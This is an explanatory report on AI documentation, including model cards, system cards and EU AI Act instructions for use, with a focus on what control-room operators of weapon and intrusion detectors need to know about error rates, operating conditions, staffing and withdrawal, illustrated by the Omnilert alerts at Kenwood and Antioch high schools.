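# Model cards and operator documentation: when to rely on an AI system and when to stop

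## What is a model card, and what does an operator need from it?

A model card is a short document that accompanies a trained machine-learning model and explains what the model is for, how well it performed in tests and what its limits are. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed the format in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which appeared at a conference on fairness and accountability in January 2019. Two related documents are the system card, which covers a whole AI product, and the instructions for use, which explain how to run a system and what its limits are. All three matter most where people act on a system's output, as control-room staff, police facial recognition teams and security analysts do.

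The operator is the person who works with a system's outputs during a task. The provider develops the system or puts it on the market. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system and employs the operators.

### An alert at Kenwood High School

In October 2025 police in Baltimore County, Maryland, handcuffed a high school student after a detection system mistook a crumpled Doritos bag for a possible firearm, Education Week (2026) reported. The system, Omnilert, searches images from 7,000 school cameras for guns and sends alerts to staff in the building and to security staff in the school system's central office. According to the school system's timeline, published by The Baltimore Banner, Omnilert sent the alert at 7:04 p.m., and safety staff had reviewed and cancelled it by 7:06. The principal did not immediately realise that it had been cancelled, according to ABC 17 News, and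 reported it to the school's resource officer at 7:17. The resource officer called the local precinct because it was after school hours, and police arrived at 7:23. The student told The Baltimore Banner that officers pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him.

*Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms* (Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek, 2014) sets out three options for an operator who can compare an alert with other information: act on it, ignore it, or check it first. Checking usually takes time that the operator could spend on other work. The Baltimore County reviewers checked and reached the right answer within two minutes. The procedure around them failed because someone who could start a police response still thought a cancelled alert was active.

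Someone also had to decide whether to keep using the system. It stayed on, under a three-year, $2.6 million contract that runs to 2027. The company and the school system both said the technology had worked as intended, and the main remedy was annual retraining for staff. A county councilman who reviewed the incident with the schools and the police said they had shown him examples in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes. Such examples are useful, but they don't show how often the system is wrong, which anyone deciding whether to keep it running needs to know.

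### The model card as its inventors proposed it

Mitchell and colleagues wrote in response to failures that people discovered only after products were in use. Commercial face recognition systems had failed to detect the face of Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, and her later research showed that such systems made disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation* (Bhat, Coursey and colleagues, 2023) recounts that developers had until then mainly compared models by their performance on a whole test set, which can hide a group or setting in which a model does badly.

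"Model Cards for Model Reporting" proposes the model card, a record of one or two pages with nine sections. The paper includes two worked examples, one for a model that detects smiles in photographs.

| Section | What belongs in it | In the smile-detector card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, contact | Google and University of Toronto researchers, 2018, version 1 |
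| Intended use | Intended uses and users, and uses out of scope | Finding smiling photos, describing images for blind people; unsuitable for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, instruments and environments that may change performance | Age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity; results cover age and gender only |
| Metrics | Error measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals |
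| Evaluation data | Test data and the reason for choosing it | Test portion of CelebA, a public set of celebrity photos |
| Training data | The same detail where possible | Training portion of CelebA |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each factor and for combinations | Error rates by age, by gender and by both together |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, mitigations | Faces of public figures; no new information inferred |
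| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, gaps in the tests | No results by race or skin type |

Mitchell and colleagues mainly wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people, instruments (such as different cameras) and environments (such as poor light or humid air). They also wanted results for combinations, since a model can perform tolerably for men and for older people but badly for older men. The smile detector had roughly this fault. A much larger share of its "smiling" verdicts were wrong for older men than for other groups, which an overall score would not have shown.

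The example card names camera type and lighting as factors that could matter, but it reports results only for age and gender. For a control room, this gap may be the most useful part of the example, because it shows a careful reader where performance is unknown. Mitchell and colleagues expected such gaps and asked developers to explain them. Omnilert's spokesperson blamed the Kenwood alert on lighting and other problems with the image, so a deployer of a similar product would want to see lighting among the factors the provider tested.

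A model card's accuracy depends on its author's honesty. The format's inventors acknowledged this and doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, so they recommended using cards alongside outside audits and other checks. Bhat and colleagues also found that the cards developers publish fall substantially short of the original proposal.

### Three documents and four readers

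A model's developer writes the model card, mainly for people who are choosing a model or building something with it. A system card has a wider subject. The developer of an AI product, often a large language model, usually publishes it when the product is released. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) describes such documents as public accounts of a model's capability and risk and of the reasoning behind its deployment. Anthropic's (2025) system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports pre-release safety tests, including tests of how the models behave when someone tries to break the company's usage policy.

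A model can differ greatly from the system it is part of. The newsletter article *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which in August 2025 combined a fast model, a reasoning model, smaller fallback models and a router that chose among them. OpenAI's main evaluations covered particular models within that product. A camera system similarly combines the detector with cameras, an alert screen and a review procedure, so good results for the detector alone do not establish how the whole system performs.

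Instructions for use have a narrower purpose. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act defines them as information the provider gives the deployer about, in particular, a system's intended purpose and proper use. The Act attaches legal duties to them. They are addressed to the deployer, so the employee using the system depends on what the employer passes on.

The operator is easy to overlook. Mitchell and colleagues listed seven kinds of reader for a model card, from model developers and policymakers to people affected by a model's outputs, but none is someone who handles alerts on a shift. *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence* (Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 39 proposals for documenting AI and found a similar imbalance, with developers making up 61% of the intended audience and end users 11%.

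At a site with an alert system, at least four people need different things from the documentation. The buyer compares products before installation and has to judge whether the test conditions resemble the site. The manager who sets policy needs to know what raising or lowering the threshold would do, how much review work the alerts will create, and what would justify switching the system off. An auditor later needs the version number, the test data and the method in enough detail to repeat the measurement. The operator on shift may have two minutes to find out how often alerts of this kind are right, what tends to fool the system, what to check, and whom to call. A single document could hold all of this, but an operator is unlikely to search through the auditor's material during an alert. User studies have tested whether people understand such documents even when they have time to read them.

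The word "operator" has different meanings in different texts. In the AI Act it covers nearly every organisation in the supply chain (providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors) but not the employee at the screen. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) uses it for companies and individuals that access its model Claude through a programming interface, typically to build products. A duty or permission for "operators" in either text may therefore not apply to control-room staff. "Withdrawal" is also ambiguous. In the Act it means keeping a system in the supply chain off the market, whereas in a control room it means ceasing to rely on a system already in use.

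### Hits, false alerts, precision and threshold

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 video clips through a weapon detector. A weapon is visible in 100 of them.

| | Weapon present | No weapon | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate is the share of real cases that the system flags, here 90 of 100, or 90%. The false alert rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, here 90 of 135, or about 67%. People often confuse the last two. In this example one alert in three is wrong, not one in twenty as the 5% false alert rate might suggest, because that rate is a share of harmless cases, while precision is a share of alerts.

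An operator starts from an alert and needs to know whether it is real, so precision is the figure that bears on the decision. Of the three figures, it is also the least transferable to other settings because, as Manzey and colleagues point out, it depends on how common real cases are as well as on the technology. The 67% comes from a test in which one clip in ten contains a weapon. Precision would be far lower at a school where almost nobody carries one.

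All of these figures depend on the threshold, the score above which the system raises an alert. If the tester raises the threshold, the detector might flag 80 of the weapons and only 18 of the harmless clips. Precision then rises to about 82% and the false alert rate falls to 2%, but the number of missed weapons doubles from 10 to 20. Moving the threshold only trades one kind of error for the other, while better technology can reduce both. Mitchell and colleagues pointed out that those who run a surveillance system may care most about what it misses, while those under surveillance may care most about false detections. They recommended that developers list all the error rates and explain which ones they prioritized, and that digital cards include a slider to show readers the results at other thresholds.

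Operators can learn part of this from experience. Manzey and colleagues assume that people who work with an alarm system learn roughly how often its alarms are right, but not its hit rate or false alert rate. This seems plausible, particularly for the hit rate, because an operator sees every alert, but a weapon that the system misses may go unnoticed. The hit rate therefore has to come from a test, and a document is the obvious place to report it.

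### Reliance that follows reliability

Over-reliance means accepting outputs one should reject, and under-reliance means rejecting outputs one should accept. Both ideas come from human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines. In a 1997 review, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance on automation "misuse", which can lead people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. They called neglecting automation or using it too little "disuse". They found that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because whoever set the balance between false alarms and misses had not considered how rare the real event was.

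*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of people relying on automation too much and too little. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In some paper mills, workers rejected automatic controllers, which undermined their potential benefits.

Manzey and colleagues produced under-reliance in four laboratory experiments, in which 256 participants handled alarms alongside other tasks. When participants could not check an alarm and at most half of the alarms were true, most of them left a significant number unanswered, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. The effect shrank dramatically once participants could look at the data behind an alarm, even when looking took more effort, though a heavier workload changed how they responded. The tasks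 were simulated and the first group of participants were students, so the size of the effect in a real control room is uncertain. Still, the experiments suggest that an operator needs to know both how often alerts are right and what to check them against.

The remedy for disuse is to show operators when to trust a system, rather than to build their trust in general. Suppose a weapon detector raises 100 alerts in daylight, of which 90 are real, and 100 at dusk, of which 30 are real. An operator who accepts every alert makes 80 mistakes, one who rejects every alert makes 120, and one who accepts the daylight alerts and rejects the dusk alerts makes 40. If the operator who rejects every alert trusted the detector more, they would make fewer mistakes in daylight but more at dusk. In practice nobody should dismiss 30 real weapons, so it is sensible to check the dusk alerts, but the operator can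 only do that selectively if someone has explained that the detector is less reliable at dusk.

Lee and See state the principle as "Design for appropriate trust, not greater trust." They use three terms for how well trust fits a system. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If a system is less capable at dusk than in daylight, an operator whose confidence barely changes has poor resolution. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment instead of to the system as a whole. To support all three, they recommend showing users the system's past performance and how it depended on the situation, and training them in its expected reliability. They also warn that providing this information does not ensure appropriate trust, because people have to be able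 to absorb it. Trust also does not determine behaviour by itself, since an operator may be too busy to act on a well-founded doubt.

### Conditions, errors, staffing and withdrawal

An operator's document therefore needs to cover four topics, and the nine sections of a model card cover two of them. One is the conditions under which the provider measured performance, including the cameras, lighting and people in the test, so that an operator can recognise when an alert comes from outside those conditions. The other is how often the system makes errors, including the hit rate and false alert rate, the threshold used to measure them, and the precision that staff should expect at their own site.

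The card has no section on staffing. Somebody has to work out how many trained people must be on duty to check the alerts, how long each check takes, and how everyone who received an alert learns the result. At Kenwood, armed police came even though the alert had been cancelled. The card also has no section on withdrawal. A deployer needs to decide in advance what would require staff to stop relying on the system, who has the authority to order that, and what procedure would replace it.

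## What must these documents say by law, and what do they say in practice?

From 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the providers of many high-risk systems to tell deployers how accurate a system is, what may affect that accuracy and how people can oversee it. Deployers will have to follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend its use if it presents a risk. The Act does not set a minimum accuracy, a number of staff or an error rate at which use must stop. Public model cards, which mostly fall outside these duties, contain much more about how to run a model than about when not to use it.

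### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

The duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines through two annexes. Annex III lists particular uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts, and mainly concerns AI that is a product covered by those laws or a safety component of one.

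The rules start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. EU legislators postponed both dates through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law. Guides that predate it, such as Safeguards AI's *Article 14 Human Oversight* (2025), still give 2 August 2026.

Annex III includes remote biometric identification, so it covers a police force that searches a crowd or recorded footage for a face. It is less clear whether the list covers a camera system that only detects guns, because the system identifies nobody and none of the listed uses plainly describes it, particularly when a school or shopping centre runs it. Tools that warn security analysts of network intrusions also seem to be mostly outside the list, because under the Act's recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components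 of critical infrastructure. Many control rooms may therefore need contracts to get the information that a police force will receive by law.

### What the instructions for use must contain

The European Commission's text of *Article 13*, consolidated in July 2026, requires providers to supply instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that deployers can understand. Its third paragraph lists what the instructions must include.

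| Item in Article 13(3) | What the provider must give | What an operator can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Provider's identity and contact details | Knowing where to report a fault |
| (b)(i) | Intended purpose | Recognising a task the provider did not design the system for |
| (b)(ii) | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, as tested and as expected in use, and known or foreseeable circumstances that may affect them | Knowing what errors to expect and when to check alerts more closely |
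| (b)(iii) | Circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights | Knowing which mistakes could seriously harm someone |
| (b)(iv), where applicable | Features that help explain an output | Seeing what set off an alert, such as the part of the image involved |
| (b)(v), when appropriate | Performance for particular people or groups | Knowing for whom a face match is less reliable |
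| (b)(vi), when appropriate | Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about training and test data | Rejecting an image that is too small or dark |
| (b)(vii), where applicable | Information for interpreting the output | Knowing what a score of 0.8 means |
| (c), if any | Changes the provider planned at the time of the original assessment | Expecting performance to shift after an update |
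| (d) | Human oversight measures | Knowing how to check, override or stop the system |
| (e) | Computing and hardware needs, expected lifetime, maintenance and updates | Noticing that maintenance is overdue |
| (f), where relevant | How to collect, store and interpret logs | Comparing past alerts with what really happened |

Item (b)(ii) is the most useful to an operator because it covers both errors and the conditions under which they become more likely. But it leaves the choice of measure largely to the provider. The weapon detector in the earlier example classified 945 of 1,000 test clips correctly, so its provider could state an accuracy of 94.5%, even though a third of its alerts were wrong. A detector that never raised an alert would have scored 90% on the same clips. A deployer should ask for the hit rate, the false alert rate and the threshold separately.

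The list requires providers to report performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and providers are the first to judge whether it is. A provider of facial recognition would struggle to justify leaving the figures out, because differences between groups are well known in that field. A provider of a gun detector might argue that the people in the picture are irrelevant, although clothing, body size and the way someone carries an object could all affect the result.

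Article 13 has no separate item for out-of-scope uses. A provider must state the intended purpose and warn of foreseeable misuse that creates risks, leaving the deployer to work out which other uses are out of scope. Item (e) similarly requires the provider to specify the computers a system needs but not the people. A provider could include staffing among the oversight measures in item (d), but the wording doesn't require it to state how many people are needed.

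### Overriding, stopping and suspending

*Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build oversight measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, a provider could build in a stop button or specify that a supervisor must review every face match.

The person who oversees the system must be able to do five things, which *EU AI Act human oversight* describes as specific capabilities:

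- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop.

Article 14(5) adds a two-person check for certain biometric matches.

These requirements mainly apply to the product. The deployer's duties matter too, because an officer with a working stop button may still fear a reprimand for pressing it. The European Commission's text of *Article 26*, as worded before the July 2026 amendments, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Even then, an override helps only if everyone who received the alert learns of the override in time, which did not happen at Kenwood High School.

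Article 26 also requires deployers to follow a system's instructions when using and monitoring it. A deployer that controls the input data must make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. For a camera system, this plausibly includes where staff mount the cameras and whether they keep the lenses clean. Deployers must keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months, which would let a control room compare its alerts with what officers found.

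The fifth paragraph requires a deployer to suspend use of a system if the deployer has reason to think that using it according to its instructions may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must also inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the public body that enforces the Act. After a serious incident, the deployer must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Police forces do not have to hand over sensitive operational data under this duty.

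The suspension clause concerns a system that is risky even when staff follow the instructions. If the risk arises because staff ignore them, for example by running a daytime detector at night, the deployer has already breached its duty to follow the instructions. In practice, control room staff may not know whether the instructions were followed when false alerts start to increase, so it would be safer to suspend the system first and investigate afterwards.

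Article 26 sets two firmer rules on when to stop, neither of which depends on how well the system works. A public authority may not use a high-risk system if it finds that the system is missing from the EU database where it should be registered. Police who use facial recognition on recorded footage to search for a particular suspect or convicted person generally need authorisation from a judge or administrative authority within 48 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on such a match alone.

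### What the Act leaves open

None of these articles sets a numerical threshold for when a control room should stop relying on a system. A deployer has to act when it has "reason to consider" that there is a risk, and reasonable managers could disagree about whether five false alerts in a week meet that standard. Article 26 does not specify who decides to stop, what the fallback is or what would justify switching the system back on. It also lets deployers organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures, so they choose how many people are on shift.

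There is a good argument for leaving numerical limits out of the Act. An airport with trained staff beside every scanner could tolerate a false alert rate that might be dangerous at a school where armed police respond. Any single limit would be too strict for some sites and too loose for others, and legislators would struggle to keep it current.

But the provider can set a numerical limit in the instructions. For example, it could require staff to suspend the detector if it misses more than one in ten seeded tests, which are known cases inserted into live work. Because deployers must follow the instructions and use them to monitor the system, that limit would have legal force at every site using the system under the Act. Providers have little commercial reason to volunteer such a limit, so buyers will probably have to ask for it before they sign.

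### Standards are still in draft

Technical standards could settle some of the detail. Once the EU cites a European standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption that it meets the corresponding requirements of the Act. The relevant drafts belong to a series called the AI trustworthiness framework. An earlier version dealt with logging, transparency and human oversight in one part, as ISS's *prSRPS EN 18229:2025*, a Serbian listing, records. The drafters have since separated them:

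| Part | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Logging | Went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| 2 | Transparency | Listed as a draft |
| 3 | Human oversight | Draft issued in the UK on 30 July 2026; German enquiry ran to 7 October 2026 |

The dates for logging come from CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and those for human oversight come from the British and German standards bodies, BSI (*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026) and DIN (2026). The transparency part will contain requirements and guidance for organisations that put AI systems on the market in any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. A related standard on quality management is further along, and the formal vote on it closed in June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The first duties apply in a year, and providers who want to know what good instructions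 look like have to work from drafts.

The United States is taking a voluntary route. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, is preparing a "zero draft", a preliminary text for standards bodies to develop. In September 2025, NIST published an *Extended Outline* (2025) that proposed templates for documenting datasets and models, and it asked reviewers which parts should be mandatory. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the full draft, followed in July 2026. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to submit a final version to the American committee that feeds into ISO and IEC, the international standards organisations. The text could become a standard only if that committee and its international counterpart both took it up.

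The July draft requires very little. Its basic template for models has eight headings, and a developer must complete only the one that identifies the model. Governance is recommended, and the rest, including intended use, evaluation and maintenance, are optional. A card that only identifies the model could therefore conform. A more detailed version of the template recommends intended use, evaluation results and monitoring, and in some circumstances known limitations. Out-of-scope use is still optional, even though Amironesei and Dunietz note that stating such a use can reduce the risk of someone trying it by accident. Results under changed conditions are also optional, though a control room would want them for rain or dusk.

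The draft also covers only the model's architecture and parameters, not filters or other components that process the model's output. For an alert system, this leaves out much of what the operator deals with. The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, had asked for clearer guidance on whole systems in its response to the 2025 outline, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. NIST left that to future work because it considers documentation practice for systems less mature.

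Both choices make sense for a text that has to suit every kind of model and attract volunteers, but they mean a buyer would learn little from a vendor's claim to follow the NIST template. Amironesei and Dunietz expect public documents to be less thorough than those a company gives its customers, so a buyer has good reason to ask for the fuller version.

### What published cards contain

Most of the evidence on real model cards comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. Its card template prompts developers to describe a model's uses, risks and test results. But Bajcsy and Keyrouz (2026), in *Toward Reusability of AI Models Using Dynamic Updates of AI Documentation*, found no card for about a third of the models they counted there in December 2025 (753,881 of 2.3 million).

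The cards that do exist have long been uneven. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies that found large variation in how developers completed sections such as intended use, evaluation and limitations. One of them, by Liang and colleagues in 2024, analysed 32,000 cards. Few cards follow a common structure. Bajcsy and Keyrouz compared card headings with NIST's 2025 outline, using a lenient test that required only about a quarter of a heading to match. Only 54% of cards for 39 of the most popular models had even one heading that matched the model template, compared with 35% for 92 more typical models.

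Three other studies looked at the contents more closely. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) examined whether popular models perform well and have good documentation. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed existing cards to build a scoring system. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared cards with ethical AI guidelines. Their results appear below beside those of Wu and colleagues, who studied what makes a model popular.

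| Study | Cards examined | Method | Findings on the limits of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadasi and colleagues | 500 models that classify the sentiment of a text | Four people checked 39 items from the Hugging Face template | Out-of-scope use missing from 99%; bias, risks and limitations from 96% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards for varied models | Rated each topic as detailed, mentioned or absent | Out-of-scope use present in about 60% |
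| Puhlfürß and colleagues | 10 cards, five praised in earlier studies and five for trending models | Read them against 43 requirements | Almost all gave intended uses; fewer gave limitations or inappropriate uses |
| Wu and colleagues | 18 popular cards | Keyword check | Intended use, limitations, risks or misuse covered in 12 |

### Why the figures differ

Out-of-scope use was missing from nearly every card in one study and from fewer than half in another. The choice of models explains part of the difference. Kadasi and colleagues took the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment models, but the top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads. The other 400 were barely used, and many may be student exercises or experiments that nobody meant to document. Within the sample, models with more downloads tended to have fuller cards, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. The 99% figure for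 missing out-of-scope use is therefore probably too high for models that companies build products on.

Wu and colleagues, by contrast, collected 2.67 million models, removed recent, small and little-liked ones, and took the 18 cards from the most popular tenth of the remaining 66,909. Popular models had longer cards, with a median of 451 words against 234 for unpopular ones when ranked by downloads, so it isn't surprising that more of the sampled cards mentioned limits.

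The studies also counted different things. Kadasi and colleagues' annotators looked for out-of-scope use as a separate item. Wu and colleagues' keyword check accepted any mention of intended use, limitations, risk or misuse, so a card that listed only intended uses could pass. Mamirov and colleagues included superficial mentions in their 60%.

Chance could also explain the difference between 12 of 18 cards and the 60% from Mamirov and colleagues, because a result of 12 in 18 is compatible with a true share of anywhere from roughly 40% to 85%. The 1% from Kadasi and colleagues is too low for chance to explain. No study measured the same kind of card in the same way twice, so the three figures don't show that documentation improved rapidly between 2025 and 2026.

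### Why a completed section may not help an operator

Suppose a card for a weapon detector includes the sentence "Performance may vary in poor lighting." An auditor could reasonably record that the card discloses limitations, but an operator who gets an alert at dusk would learn almost nothing from it. A more useful version might read: "In tests under street lighting, the detector found 60 of 100 weapons and flagged 12 of 100 harmless clips. Check a second camera before calling police." Most of the audits would count both versions as information about limits. Mamirov and colleagues, whose scale could distinguish the two, found that cards often mentioned limitations, bias and safety tests but rarely described them in depth.

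Puhlfürß and colleagues read ten model cards, which are a fair test of good practice because half came from a list that earlier researchers had praised. All ten described the data, training or results, but none explained what factors influence the model's accuracy or how a person could override its predictions. The original model card has a section for those factors, and Article 13 will require both kinds of information for high-risk systems. The sample is very small and one researcher did most of the coding in each round, but the absence of this information from all ten cards suggests that it is at least uncommon.

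Many cards are written for programmers. In the sample that Wu and colleagues read, 17 of 18 cards had a block of computer code and 16 linked to a code repository. This helps a programmer run the model but doesn't help a control-room officer, who may find a longer card of this kind harder to use. Some cards don't even explain what the outputs mean. Kadasi and colleagues found that 23% of the sentiment models returned answers such as "Label 0" and "Label 1" without a clear explanation of which meant positive and which negative. Usage information can also be hard to find because cards put it under different section names. Mamirov and colleagues found 97 of them.

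A card can also report a real score that does not apply to the reader's data. Kadasi and colleagues tested the 500 models on 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in South Asia and neighbouring countries. The models averaged 0.41 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and the hit rate, while the scores that developers had reported on other data averaged 0.74. Some of the drop may come from the test itself, because the people who labelled the comments often disagreed. The drop is still large enough that a published score needs to be checked before anyone relies on it in a new setting.

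The same paper states that 88% of developers overstated their models' performance, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. Most cards did not identify their test data, so Kadasi and colleagues compared the reported scores with results on standard datasets that may have been different. A model can do worse on new data even if its developer exaggerated nothing. Fuller documentation also did not reliably indicate a better model, as the correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance was never higher than about 0.23.

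Summary scores for documentation have a related weakness. Mamirov and colleagues used three language models to grade public documents for 50 AI models, for under $3 in total, and several leading companies scored about 80%. Their scale gives 45 of 100 points to safety evaluations and critical risks, including chemical weapons, jailbreaks and child safety, and three points to out-of-scope use. That weighting may suit a regulator who oversees large general-purpose models, but a company could score well without telling a security analyst when to distrust an alert.

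All of these audits examined public documents, mostly for models that anyone can download. Companies that sell gun detection or facial recognition usually give their instructions to customers privately, and those instructions could be better or worse than the public documents. A vendor that builds such a product on a downloaded model will seldom find the information Article 13 requires in the model's card. It will have to test the finished system with the cameras and threshold its customers will use.

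## Under what conditions does the stated performance hold?

A published hit rate describes a system's performance on test images. It applies to a customer's site only if the cameras, light, distances and people there resemble those in the test. To let readers judge this, the provider has to name the factors that change performance, give the range it tested for each, report results within those ranges and explain what the system does outside them.

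### The cameras at Antioch High School

On 22 January 2025 a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria of Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing 16-year-old Josselin Corea Escalante and then himself. The school used Omnilert, which raised no alert before the shooting. The same product later mistook a crisp packet for a gun at Kenwood High School.

According to Musa in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school*, district officials said the software missed the gun because the student was too far from the cameras, while Omnilert's chief executive said the gun was not visible. In a later, fuller statement printed in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, Omnilert wrote that the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including only one in the cafeteria, which faced a different part of the room. The company also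 believed that the student had hidden the gun until the attack.

These explanations could all be true, but each calls for a different remedy. A longer lens helps with distance and another camera helps with direction, but neither helps with a gun in a bag. Omnilert points out that the same cafeteria camera later raised an alert when police officers drew their guns. That shows the software was running and could detect a gun somewhere in the camera's view. It doesn't show where the student stood, or whether a gun at that distance would have been large enough in the picture. A floor plan marked with the camera's field of view would help answer those questions, but neither the district nor the company included one in its published account. The explanation about camera position is plausible, but it relies on the accounts of two organisations with an interest in it.

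Antonyous Henin, a student wounded in the attack, sued Omnilert and the installer, System Integrations, on 1 May 2026, according to Security Business' *Legal Brief* (2026). He alleges that Omnilert failed to warn of limits involving camera placement, lighting, visibility and the distance of the weapon, and that the installer positioned the cameras negligently. Omnilert's defence is that the district chose where to install the software, so what the company had told the district about making that choice matters, and a court may examine it more closely.

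The document should therefore state coverage first. Suppose a gun is equally likely to be drawn anywhere on a site, and the cameras can see half of it. A detector that finds 90% of visible guns will then find 45% of the guns drawn there. The document should also state response time. The student fired ten shots within 17 seconds of entering the cafeteria, according to Maury County Source's *New Details Emerge One Year After Antioch High School Shooting* (2026). Omnilert's chief executive told Musa that the system usually starts an emergency response less than 20 seconds after detecting a weapon, so even a well-placed camera might not have brought a response before the last shot.

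### Ranges, results and behaviour outside the range

Two camera makers publish some of the conditions their products need. Pelco (2023) gives them in an installation guide for its cameras, which detect people and vehicles. Keenfinity's *Which is the detection distance for weapons with IVA Pro* gives them for a gun detector.

| Factor | Pelco, people and vehicles | Keenfinity, guns |
|---|---|---|
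| Light | At least 8 lux on the target | At least 200 lux |
| Distance and resolution | At least 30 pixels per metre on newer cameras | Gun fills at least 5% of the image height |
| Angle | Tilt within 30° of horizontal, 45° at most | No view from directly above |
| Time in view | At least 2 seconds | At least 1 second |
| Obstruction and crowding | Whole body visible for best results; avoid crowded areas | Less than half of the gun hidden |
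| Weather | Add other detection methods when visibility is low | No limit given |
| People | Walking upright | No limit given |

The gun detector needs 25 times as much light as the person detector. A lit street at night may have only about 10 lux (a measure of the light falling on a surface), so a camera that reliably finds people there could be useless for finding guns. Distance also matters. In Keenfinity's example, one camera model can detect a 20-centimetre gun from 2.7 metres at its widest lens setting and from 12.6 metres at its narrowest. These figures don't apply to Omnilert's product, but they show that "too far from the camera" can mean a few metres.

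Neither maker's guidance gives a hit rate or false alert rate for these ranges. Pelco recommends at least 8 lux, but doesn't say whether the camera finds 95% or 70% of people at that level. A hit rate also depends on the counting method. Keenfinity counts an alarm if the software detects the gun at least once in a video sequence, so a detection near the end of a long clip counts the same as an immediate one.

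The documentation should also describe the people and objects in the test. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second test set with harder cases that the workplace may rarely see, such as children or elderly people. For a perimeter camera, those cases should include people who crawl, use wheelchairs or wear bulky coats. *How AI is Closing the Loop*, a vendor's article in Security Today, argues that most detectors learn from close, well-lit pictures unlike surveillance footage. The vendor sells an alternative, but a buyer can check the claim by asking to see some of the test images.

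Outside its stated conditions, a system may keep running with more errors, show a warning or stop. Running on without a warning is the most dangerous because the operator sees no alert whether the area is empty or the detector has missed someone. Stopping without a warning has the same effect. Pelco supports detection on the movable versions of two cameras only in their home position, so an operator who turns one to follow a suspect may lose automatic detection without realising it.

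### Failures in combination

A detector can cope with darkness and with rain but fail on a rainy night. These invented results come from 620 clips that each show an intruder:

| | Dry | Rain | All weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 380 of 400 found (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 470 of 500 (94%) |
| Night | 90 of 100 (90%) | 6 of 20 (30%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
| All hours | 470 of 500 (94%) | 96 of 120 (80%) | 566 of 620 (91%) |

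A provider that reports each factor separately would publish 80% for night and 80% for rain, and a reader could not discover the 30% for rainy nights. A provider that starts from dry daylight and changes one factor at a time would do worse, because it would publish 90% for each and never test a rainy night.

Combinations of conditions can impair detection by real cameras. Pelco warns that headlights reflected from wet roads interfere with detection, mainly at night, and that a person in white clothes may be hard to detect against snow. White clothes and snow are each harmless alone, but there is little contrast between them.

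Model cards are already meant to report results for combinations of conditions. Mitchell and colleagues note that confidence intervals become especially important when a developer divides results this finely. In the example, 6 hits out of 20 is compatible with a true hit rate from about 15% to 52%. That range is too wide to compare two products, but it is enough reason for an operator not to rely on the detector on rainy nights.

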